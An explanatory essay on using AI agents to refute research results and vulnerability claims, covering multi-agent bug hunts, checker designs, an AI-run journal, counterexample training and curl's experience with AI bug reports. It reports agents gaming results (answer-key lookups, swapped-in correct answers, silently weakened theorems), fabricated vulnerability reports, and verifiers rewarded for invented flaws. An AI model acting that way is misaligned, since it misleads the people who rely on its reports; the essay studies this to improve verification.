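The most detailed field report combines all these differences with testing. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Abhinav Agarwal describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the written standard for the programming language C++. The result on trial was always a claim that some defect existed, so the refuters had to show that it did not. Agarwal worked alone and revised the procedure along the way. Its final form was:

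| Stage | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Search | At least three agents look for possible defects in different parts of the software, each with different background material. Each must also explain why its own candidate might be wrong. |
| A | One agent argues that the defect is real and two argue that it is not. The opponents see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. |
| B | Two agents argue for the defect and three against it. One opponent sees everything so far, one sees only the claim, and one is a stronger model with a partial summary. |
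| C | Agents run a test to find out whether the defect occurs, and opponents challenge its claimed severity. |
| D | A model from another family criticises the claim after seeing only a short summary and where to look in the code. |

A candidate passed Stage A only if the advocate's case was plausible and neither opponent could refute it by pointing to the code. In Stages A and B, the agents worked separately and an orchestrating agent compared their arguments. Agarwal reviewed the final candidates and could overrule the agents.

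The agents rejected about 135 of some 171 candidate security flaws, or 79%. In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure, they rejected 25 of 30. Agarwal estimates that Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest. These figures are rough because Agarwal assigned most rejections to stages afterwards. At those rates, about 37 of the 171 candidates would reach Stage C. Since about 36 survived overall, the later stages would have rejected almost none.

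Some of the surviving claims were right. Software maintainers accepted some fixes, and four flaws received identifiers in the public register of security vulnerabilities. The 79% is harder to interpret, because nobody measured how many of the rejected flaws were real.

The procedure's worst failure, the non-existent encryption flaw mentioned earlier, happened before testing was required. Agents reported that an encryption library responded differently to two kinds of invalid message, which could have helped an attacker read encrypted data. According to Agarwal's summary, more than 80 agents agreed that the flaw was real, but the more detailed account mentions only ten dedicated reviewers, all of whom confirmed it.

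Another agent, starting fresh, then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The flaw would have made certain responses differ, but they were identical, so the flaw did not exist. All the earlier agents had made the same false assumption about what the software did after one of its checks succeeded.

If each of the ten reviewers had an even chance of noticing the false assumption, independently of the others, all ten would have missed it only about once in a thousand times. Their agreement is much easier to explain if the assumption was hard for that kind of model to question. In the formula, a(f) was close to 1 for this error, and neither adding readers nor instructing them to refute the result lowered it enough. The agent that ran the test did not have to question the assumption, because the software's response contradicted it.

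In another campaign, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw. They argued that only an enormous file could trigger it, and that an attacker had no plausible way to deliver one. Agarwal then gave an agent the opposite task of looking for ways the flaw could matter. It searched the possible file settings and found a combination that triggered the flaw with a very small file. The flaw later received a public identifier.

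This rescue is probably the clearest sign in the report that an agent's task can change where it looks. The instruction to refute created the blind spot, because the refuters stopped once they had a good reason to reject the claim. The agent told to defend the claim had a reason to keep looking, and it found what they had missed. Someone who assigns several refuters to a result may therefore also want an agent that tries to rescue it, particularly if the refuters all reject it.

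The reviewer from another family contributed less, at least by number, rejecting about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. In one campaign it also found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved, and three bugs they had missed. Agarwal reports that further agents from the first family did not catch these bugs. This supports the idea that a second family misses different errors, though one campaign is a small sample and the outside model may have been better at this kind of code.

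Agarwal acknowledges three limits: one person with expertise in the field chose the targets, refined the instructions and made the final decisions; nobody has repeated the work independently; and there were no ablations, meaning trials that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. Without ablations, the study can't show whether neutral reviewers with the same isolation, outside model and tests would have done as well as opponents instructed to refute. Agarwal also cites Song's original finding in support of fresh contexts, but Song has since narrowed that finding.

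### The instruction to refute on its own

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the instruction to refute, although it covers an AI assistant's actions rather than research results. The assistant carries out requests in simulated everyday apps. Before any action that would change something, the same model checks the action with the same earlier conversation in its context, so neither a different model family nor a fresh context can explain the results.

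In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. An assistant that looks for support can confirm the total and the guest list, then charge everyone on it. An assistant that asks how the action could be wrong has a reason to look for guests who didn't come, and may find a message from someone who cancelled.

The experiment varied whether the checker asked how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. It also varied whether the checker wrote down its list of points before looking for evidence or formed them as it went along. The table shows the percentage of tasks the assistant completed correctly on the harder part of the AppWorld benchmark.

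| Question | Points written down first | Points formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the checker how the action could be wrong added 5.6 percentage points when it had to write down its suspicions before testing them, and 0.1 when it did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and tests suspicions together tends to raise those it expects to settle easily. Writing them down first also obliges the model to give a verdict on each. The 5.6-point gain is uncertain because the same method's results varied between runs in a similar test, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

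Oh and colleagues also recorded where the checkers looked, which bears more directly on blind spots. They compared their full method, which looks for evidence against an action, with ACCORD, an existing method that looks for evidence that an action is right. In 53% of the tasks that ACCORD's assistant failed, the checker had never looked in the app where the fault lay, compared with 11% for the full method.

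The refuting checker also rejected the assistant's final action in 21% of the tasks that failed and 3% of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected it in 2% and 4%, respectively. A lower threshold for objecting would have raised both percentages, so the refuting checker was better at telling failures from successes at this last step. But across all checks it rejected 54% of actions, compared with 8% for ACCORD, and it generally cost more to run. The contrast may come partly from ACCORD's explicit instruction to approve actions by default.

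The method reduced every kind of mistake that Oh and colleagues counted. Compared with ACCORD, it left 35% fewer necessary changes undone, made 39% fewer changes with wrong values, and made 26% fewer unwanted changes. This looks more like a lower error rate overall than an opposite error profile. Both may have occurred, since a checker that looks in more places should find more mistakes of every kind.

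The only evidence that the instruction to refute helps is therefore a modest gain on one benchmark, and that gain almost disappeared when the checker did not have to write down its suspicions first. It is unknown whether the same gain would appear for research results. The comparison of neutral and refuting prompts suggested earlier could settle this if the producer's own model checked each project many times under both prompts.

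Researchers could then estimate how often the model misses each planted error under each prompt, and calculate the covariance between its miss rates and the producer's. If the instruction only makes the model more diligent, its miss rates will fall, but the errors that were hardest for the producer will still be the hardest for the model. If the instruction makes the model look in different places from the producer, the covariance will fall, perhaps without any improvement in average recall. The covariance between repeated readings by one auditor cannot be negative, because for two identical checkers it equals the variance of their miss rates.

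## How a refuter tests a result

A refuter can read a paper, check its numbers or run something new. The table lists six methods by how much new evidence they produce, starting at none and ending with a new experiment. Later methods are not necessarily more conclusive, since one counterexample can settle a question that a large experiment leaves open.

| Method | What the refuter needs | What the adjudicator receives | What the refuter can miss |
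|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for gaps | The paper, and preferably the code | A passage and a reason to doubt it | Anything absent from the text; whether the gap changes the result |
| Tracing numbers to their source | The paper and the saved result files | The entry behind each number, or a list of numbers without a clear source | Faults in the experiment that produced the number |
| Recomputing from saved outputs | Raw outputs, such as a model's answer to every question | A new value for the reported number | Faults already present in the outputs |
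| Removing a suspected artefact | A specific suspicion, and the data or code to test it | The size of the result without the artefact | Artefacts that nobody suspects |
| Searching for a counterexample | A claim that a single case could break | One case that anyone can check | A counterexample outside the range searched |
| Running a new experiment | Time, money and an agreed criterion | Evidence from data the producer never used | The reason the result failed |

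### Reading for gaps

Most of these methods appear in one large experiment, *A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 AI agents worked in 35 laboratories for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. The people who ran the laboratories chose the topics and provided the machines and money, but were meant to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most experiments used language models small enough for other agents to check the results by running the code. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, whose AI referees produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

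The referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, so the objection was still true of the experiment but no longer refuted the paper's claim. The journal's editor, also an AI agent, wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If the corrected drafts are counted as sound, the referees had a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 63% and a d′ of about 0.2, barely better than chance. These estimates are rough because there were only 16 drafts of each kind.

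Twenty-one configurations of text-only AI judges also failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. This weakens one of the study's own findings, in which two text-only Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with similar human preprints and scored the agents' work about two points out of ten higher for rigour and slightly lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) put the novelty result in its headline. Some separate evidence supports that result. Among papers on how models can keep learning without forgetting, 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

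Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because of a problem with the journal's credits, the editor read the code behind three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found that none of it matched the claims. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A referee with only the papers could not have seen any of this unless the producers had described it.

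Mathematical proofs usually have no output files, so a refuter has to read the argument. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some AI agents try to prove unsolved statements and others check the attempts. It identifies seven ways such systems fail, two of which are especially relevant to refuters. One is unfocused checking, in which an agent that had to examine the problem statement, the citations, the structure and every step at once spread its attention too thinly and missed critical errors.

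An agent that cannot prove a statement may also silently alter it by adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion or proving only a special case, and then present the outcome as the original theorem. Every line of the proof can then be correct, so a refuter who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong. Computer-checked proofs have the same weakness, because the computer checks the proof only against the statement someone entered. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mentions an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the stated theorem differs from its version in the proof-checking language Lean.

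QED now checks proofs in two stages. A verifier first compares the original problem word by word with what the proof actually proves, then checks completeness, citations and structure. Another verifier examines the individual steps only if the first finds no fault. In one configuration, the system accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and mathematicians agreed with all 17. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 20%. Nobody measured how many of the 197 rejected attempts were sound. An and colleagues tested some of their design choices by removing them, but not these two, so the evidence for them is mainly what the team saw during development.

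### Tracing numbers to their source

A refuter who has the producer's files can check where each number in the paper came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond fabrication* for papers that nine AI agents had written about open research problems. An AI judge had already failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. That count depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, a second judge passed 12, while the first had passed six.

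Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place, though people tend to describe such failures as fabrication. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, of which 211 were results rather than settings. The files supported 158 of the 211. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source there. The 81% estimate adjusts for how the researchers chose the sample.

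One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was meant to beat. Another reported that a method multiplied a cost by 1.57, but the matching entry in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for the reported value catches few of these errors. The files contain so many numbers that the search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported values in papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different decoy values, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the number only if its match is good enough and better than every decoy's.

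Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 had the right source. But it certified only about a third of all the numbers that had the right source. Most of the numbers it left uncertified also had the right source, including 19 of the 31 in the sample the researchers had kept aside for a final test. A refuter who reported every uncertified number as an error would therefore usually be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. The two work well together. Both accepted the same 52 of the numbers not used to tune the program, and 51 of those were correct. A refuter could run the program first, use a model to sort the remainder, and send the doubtful cases to a person.

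Even a confirmed mismatch may be too small to matter. The AI judge found papers that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and ten training runs when there had been nine. The adjudicator still has to decide whether the correct figure would change the conclusion. Tracing a number also doesn't test the experiment that produced it. In the invented example of the leaked test, the producer's 78% would match the results file.

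### Recomputing from saved outputs

A refuter can recompute a reported figure from the raw outputs without repeating the experiment. Producers can make this easy by keeping good records. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When some of the agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the automated research system in Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer from another model family does a similar check, rerunning the study from its records before the producer revises the paper.

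A result can have serious faults even if every number in it can be recomputed exactly. For example, if a script replaced a model's failed attempts with correct answers before the outputs were saved, recomputing the score from those outputs gives the same inflated figure. The editor could find this fault by reading the code, but someone auditing the outputs probably could not.

Recomputing is more useful when the refuter changes the calculation to test an objection. A guest editor at the agents' journal turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the producers' deposited data. The scripts overturned the study's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%).

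So the referees' ratings were somewhat informative, but not enough to act on. If the journal had taken every major objection as proof that the headline result was wrong, about half of those refutations would have been false. An adjudicator who tested only the major objections would have missed 24 of the 101 that succeeded. When a script is quick to write and run, it makes sense to test all the objections, whatever their rating.

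These are percentages of objections, and several objections may concern the same study, so they don't give the share of studies that were wrong. The guest editor also had to decide what calculation each criticism implied, and another editor might have written different scripts and overturned a different number of conclusions.

### Removing a suspected artefact

A hundred seconds after the editor warned about the three faulty submissions, another agent audited its own study. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The producer acted as its own refuter, presumably because it had learned from the warning what kind of fault to look for.

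The agents also had less reason than most producers to protect a positive result. Negative results earned as much credit and as many citations as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own work before publishing it.

The drop from 91.7% to 64.6% is stronger evidence than a remark that the benchmark "may have leaked", because it measures how much of the result depended on the leak. The refuter should report the size of the drop as well as the loss of statistical significance, because removing data shrinks the sample, and that alone can make a real effect lose significance.

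As a simple control, the refuter can remove the same amount of data at random. In the invented example, dropping the 250 leaked questions reduced the gain from 8 points to 0.7. Dropping 250 questions at random would leave the gain at about 8 points, so the smaller sample cannot explain the change. If random removal had also eliminated the gain, the refuter would have learned only that the result was fragile.

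The method depends on the refuter suspecting the right problem. In one case, agents sent a service too many requests, plotted the thousands of error messages it returned, and interpreted the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Removing the failed requests would have exposed the mistake in minutes, but someone first had to question whether the plotted points were measurements.

### Searching for a counterexample

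One counterexample refutes a claim that allows no exceptions, such as a theorem about every function of a certain kind or a claim that a program sorts any list correctly. The refuter may need years to find the counterexample, but the adjudicator only has to check it.

The Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1939, is a recent example. It concerns polynomial functions that turn n complex numbers into n others. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, inputs that are close enough together always have different outputs. The conjecture was that no two inputs could then share an output, however far apart, and that another polynomial function would undo the first.

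In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this function is −2 everywhere, so it satisfies the conjecture's condition. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the second input by hand. There, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the three outputs are:

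- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Calculating the determinant takes longer by hand, but it is routine for a computer.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao said that the counterexample could be checked extremely quickly, but thought brute force was highly unlikely to find it. For a typical function of this size, the Jacobian determinant would be a long polynomial. Well over a thousand of its coefficients had to cancel to leave the constant −2, far more than anyone could expect to cancel by luck.

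Because the check is so easy, it doesn't matter whether the refuter is an expert, an amateur or an AI model. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to check the whole argument. The entry has the same date as Alpöge's announcement. A long proof of the conjecture would have been much harder to check, because an error in any step could have invalidated it.

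The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open. The counterexample alone does not show why it works, but mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao's post describes. If the search had failed, that would have been weak evidence for the conjecture, which had stood for 87 years.

Most results in experimental science are about averages, so a single exception does not refute them. If a new training method raises accuracy by five points overall, one question that the old model answered better is not a counterexample. A refuter can still look for counterexamples in the parts of such a study that are supposed to work without exception, such as the code that marks the answers.

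Researchers have begun to train models for this task. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) started with undergraduate theorems and removed one assumption at a time, which often makes a theorem false. They kept 4,707 false statements, each with a program that checks whether a proposed counterexample satisfies all the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion. Humans checked 177 of the programs' decisions and found 97.7% to be correct.

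The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate worked counterexamples, then rewarded it according to the program's verdicts. They tried one reward that gave partial credit for satisfying some of the conditions and another that gave credit only for a complete counterexample.

| Model | False statements refuted | True theorems recognised as true |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% |
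| After imitation | 35% | 0% |
| Then rewarded with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Then rewarded only for a complete counterexample | 50% | 65% |

Imitation hardly improved the model's ability to refute false statements, and the small gain could be due to chance. But it stopped the model from recognising any of 347 true theorems under the same kind of prompt. When asked directly whether each theorem was true, the imitating model called 70% of them false. It had learned what counterexamples look like but not when they exist. For one true theorem about limits of continuous functions, for example, it offered a famous sequence that violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

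The two rewards differ in how they treat a model that declines to give a counterexample. Under partial credit, a well-formed but wrong counterexample earned at least 0.10, while declining was penalised by 0.20. Under the stricter reward both earned zero, so the model could decline when it was unsure. This was enough to restore its ability to recognise true theorems, even though every statement in its training was false. The result is consistent with the behaviour of the critics trained through debate, which learned to object to nearly everything when conceding was never rewarded. On a test with only false statements, the two rewarded models would have looked like equally good refuters.

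Finding counterexamples may also be a different skill from solving problems. Zouak and colleagues cite REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark on which models solved around 48% of algorithmic problems but found counterexamples less than 9% of the time. Those models are now old, and training may have since narrowed the gap.

### Running a new experiment

A new experiment can settle a question that reading cannot, as a single test did for the encryption flaw that more than 80 agents had endorsed. But its result is easy to misread. Of 552 abstracts in *A Society of AI Scientists* that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A refuter who runs a small experiment and finds nothing significant risks the same mistake, because the data may be compatible with both the producer's claim and its opposite.

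A refuter who runs many experiments also has a higher risk of a false alarm. If each experiment has a 10% chance of giving one, five independent experiments have a 41% chance of giving at least one. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, address this with POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute scientific hypotheses but never prove them. Its agents could in principle order laboratory experiments, but Huang and colleagues ran the system only on existing datasets.

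POPPER works as follows:

1. It takes a hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein. The null hypothesis is the opposite: ZAP70 does not regulate it.
2. An AI agent looks for something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as no correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent sees the names of the tables and columns but not the data, so it cannot choose a test whose outcome it already knows.
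3. Another model rates how strongly the null hypothesis implies this statement. If the link is weak, the first agent has to propose another test.
4. A second agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value. This is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme if the narrower statement, here "no correlation", is true.
5. A formula turns the p-value into an e-value: e = κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If κ is ½, this is 1 / (2√p).
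6. POPPER multiplies the e-values. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false positive, it rejects the null hypothesis and stops. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit.

An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most $1. Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 10% chance of reaching $10, no matter when they stop. With α set to 0.1, POPPER therefore rejects the null hypothesis only if the product reaches 10.

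For the ZAP70 case, Huang and colleagues published the p-values and running totals. The totals imply that κ was ½ and that a test that failed to run counted as 0.5.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Effects of genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity | None: no result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
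| 4 | Links between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passed 10, so POPPER rejected the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2 production. This counts as support for the scientist's claim that ZAP70 does regulate it. Despite its name, POPPER tries to falsify only the null hypothesis, so a product below 10 would have left the claim unvalidated but not refuted.

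The rejection is also valid only if the null hypothesis implies the narrower statements. Two genes can be active in the same cells without one regulating the other, so a test could correctly reject "no correlation" while "does not regulate" was still true. The relevance check in step 3 is supposed to prevent this. POPPER wrongly validated 8% of false hypotheses about interleukin-2 with the check and 34% without it. The check was somewhat lenient, passing 85% of a sample of proposed tests when human raters would have passed 77%.

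Across three sets of hypotheses, POPPER validated 58% to 64% of the true ones and wrongly validated 8% to 10% of the false ones, close to or below the 10% target. But Huang and colleagues made the false cases by shuffling columns of data, which probably removes most misleading correlations along with the real ones. The error rates may therefore be higher on real data, where two things are often correlated for a reason other than the one proposed. The rates also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model tested, POPPER wrongly validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

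POPPER would not help against the leaked test. The null hypothesis would be "the extra training does not raise the score", and the 8-point gain on the whole test, including the leaked questions, would help to reject it.

A refuter can use the same arithmetic by making the producer's claim the null hypothesis. Suppose the claim is a gain of at least 4 points on unseen science questions, and the refuter tests it on three fresh batches. Under this hypothesis, the p-values are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.01, and the e-values are 2.5, 1.1 and 5, which multiply to about 14. This refutes the claim if the two sides agreed on a 10% risk of refuting a true claim. If they agreed on 5%, the product has to reach 20, so the refuter needs another batch. The risk stays within the agreed limit only if the refuter chooses each test before seeing its data and multiplies in every result, including those that favour the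 producer.

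## False refutations and how to catch them

Suppose the producer in the leaked-test example cleans its training data and repeats the experiment, and this time the 8-point gain is real. A refuter might still claim that 250 test questions leaked when none of them is in the training data. It might find two questions that did leak and call the result worthless, although two questions in 1,000 can account for at most 0.2 of the 8 points. Or it might score the models only on the test's 90 chemistry questions. The gain there might also be 8 points, but the margin of error on so few questions is about 9, so the refuter could truthfully report that the gain is not statistically significant.

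All of these are false refutations. A search of the training data shows that one leak was invented, and simple arithmetic shows that the other, though real, hardly matters. The chemistry objection is harder to dismiss because every number in it is correct.

### Invented flaws

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations, have documented how false reports burdened them. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project launched a bug bounty in April 2019. It paid $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg said that the top prize was "why every report is labeled critical".

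Language models made such reports very easy to write. Stenberg debunks one in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function it described did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging tool's output was made up. Such a report looks like a refutation with evidence, and a maintainer has to check the evidence to find out it is fictional.

By the time the bounty closed on January 31, 2026, the share of reports that the maintainers could confirm as real vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%. LWN reports that Stenberg had tried other remedies first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the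 project's policy, which concludes that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Reports dropped substantially after the bounty ended, but Stenberg noted in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the project had also changed reporting platforms, which may have put people off. In March it returned to the old platform without restoring the rewards. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a later post by Stenberg, says that the number of reports then doubled and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%. In October Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that most reports were now accurate and often came with a reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem. AI tools improved over the same months,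 which may explain more of the change than the end of the bounty does.

### Inflated flaws

In November 2026 the curl team received 45 vulnerability reports at once from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source software. Stenberg gives the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 |
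| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so the scanner rarely invented flaws. Its usual mistake was to call an ordinary bug a vulnerability, which it did in 80% of its reports, compared with an average of about 43% in the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

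The exaggeration was mostly slight, since the scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more of the same reports a year earlier. The confirmed rate is therefore a poor measure of a refuter's honesty or accuracy. The scanner's 11% is not far above the bounty's 5%, although the scanner's reports were far better.

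These reports may not have been much quicker to judge. Stenberg estimates in his slides that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. This makes sense because one search is enough to dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but a maintainer has to understand a real bug before deciding whether an attacker could use it.

A refuter's claim to have confirmed a flaw does not replace this work. According to Stenberg's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, an Anthropic model labelled five findings in curl "confirmed" in May 2026, and the maintainers agreed with one. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already disclosed, much like the objections that AI referees repeated on corrected drafts. The fifth was just a bug. Ignoring such reports would still be a mistake. Stenberg's newsletter of November 14, 2026 says that curl joined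 the scanning programme because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability in curl.

### Choosing an analysis that hides the effect

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same data from a US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. Both agents had to make defensible choices. The table puts their results in the same units. The depression score runs from 0 to 27, and vitamin D is in nanomoles per litre of blood.

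| | Agent told to find a link | Agent told to find none |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

Each agent got the answer it was asked for. But the second result doesn't refute the first, because its confidence interval is more than twice as wide and includes −0.045. Under the kind of criterion described earlier, where a claim fails only if the whole interval lies on the wrong side of an agreed threshold, the second analysis would probably leave the claim undecided. It becomes a false refutation when someone treats its failure to find a link as evidence that no link exists.

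The agents' prompts, which GPT-5.2 wrote, also largely specified the two analyses. The first agent had to use the survey's weights, which make the sample represent the population, and adjust for income, education and several other factors. The second had to ignore the survey's design in its main analysis and adjust for little more than age and sex. Its prompt also suggested restricting the sample, for example to college graduates. Each agent could try another analysis if the first did not give the desired result. The experiment therefore shows that a person can easily obtain opposite headlines from one dataset, but not how often an agent told only to refute a claim would choose a misleading analysis.

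Human replicators have the same freedom. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, call it "null hacking" when replicators misuse this freedom to look for an analysis in which an effect disappears. Researchers have long worried about original investigators looking for an analysis that produces an effect. Replicators have a similar motive, because a failure to replicate a famous finding attracts more attention than a success.

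Their example is a dispute over voter turnout. In 2011, Bryan and other colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote after a survey about "being a voter" than after one about "voting". Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this twice with much larger samples and reported no effect either time. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the second test.

Gerber's team had adjusted its estimates for 120 covariates, variables such as gender, state and whether someone had voted in each of 15 earlier elections. Many of them overlapped so heavily that the software dropped 25. With the remaining 95, 232 of the 3,078 participants had an excessive influence on the estimated effect by a standard test, while nobody did in simpler models.

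Bryan and colleagues used a specification curve, which means running and reporting every analysis that a reasonable researcher might choose, to avoid just substituting their own favourite model. They ran 1,200 models, including ones with the replicators' choices. In the median estimate, the word "voter" raised turnout by 2.9 percentage points, and 42% of the models gave a statistically significant effect. To see how often this many significant results would arise by chance, they shuffled the labels recording which survey each person had received 10,000 times, rerunning all the models each time. Only 3.4% of the shuffled datasets produced as many.

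They then looked at people who took the survey one or two days before the election. Here 216 of 218 models gave a significant effect, and the two exceptions were the models with the replicators' exact covariates. All 218 models use data from largely the same people, so they amount to far fewer than 218 separate confirmations.

Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they are not impartial. They used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. They also chose those two days after an algorithm found a stronger effect on them, although they had a good reason to leave out election day, when many participants had probably already voted. Their reanalysis is stronger evidence that the refutation was unsound than that the original effect is real.

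A specification curve would have exposed this, because the models with those 95 covariates gave far lower estimates than any others. Registering the analysis in advance would not have prevented it, since a replicator can register a model with 95 covariates. An AI refuter can run hundreds of analyses with little effort, so an adjudicator can reasonably ask for all of them whenever a refutation depends on one. The two sides should first agree on which analyses to include, or they will argue about it later.

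### Checking that the flaw exists

A reward for the right verdict can teach a model to invent flaws, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found while training a model to check mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and gives it a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs. If their score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is:

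R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its ninth step is wrong. A verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward of 1, whether it points to the ninth step or to a non-existent error in the fourth. The reward does not depend on whether the listed problems are real, so training does not discourage the verifier from making them up.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's reports. Mathematicians graded a set of reports on whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades. Its own grade, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

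R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

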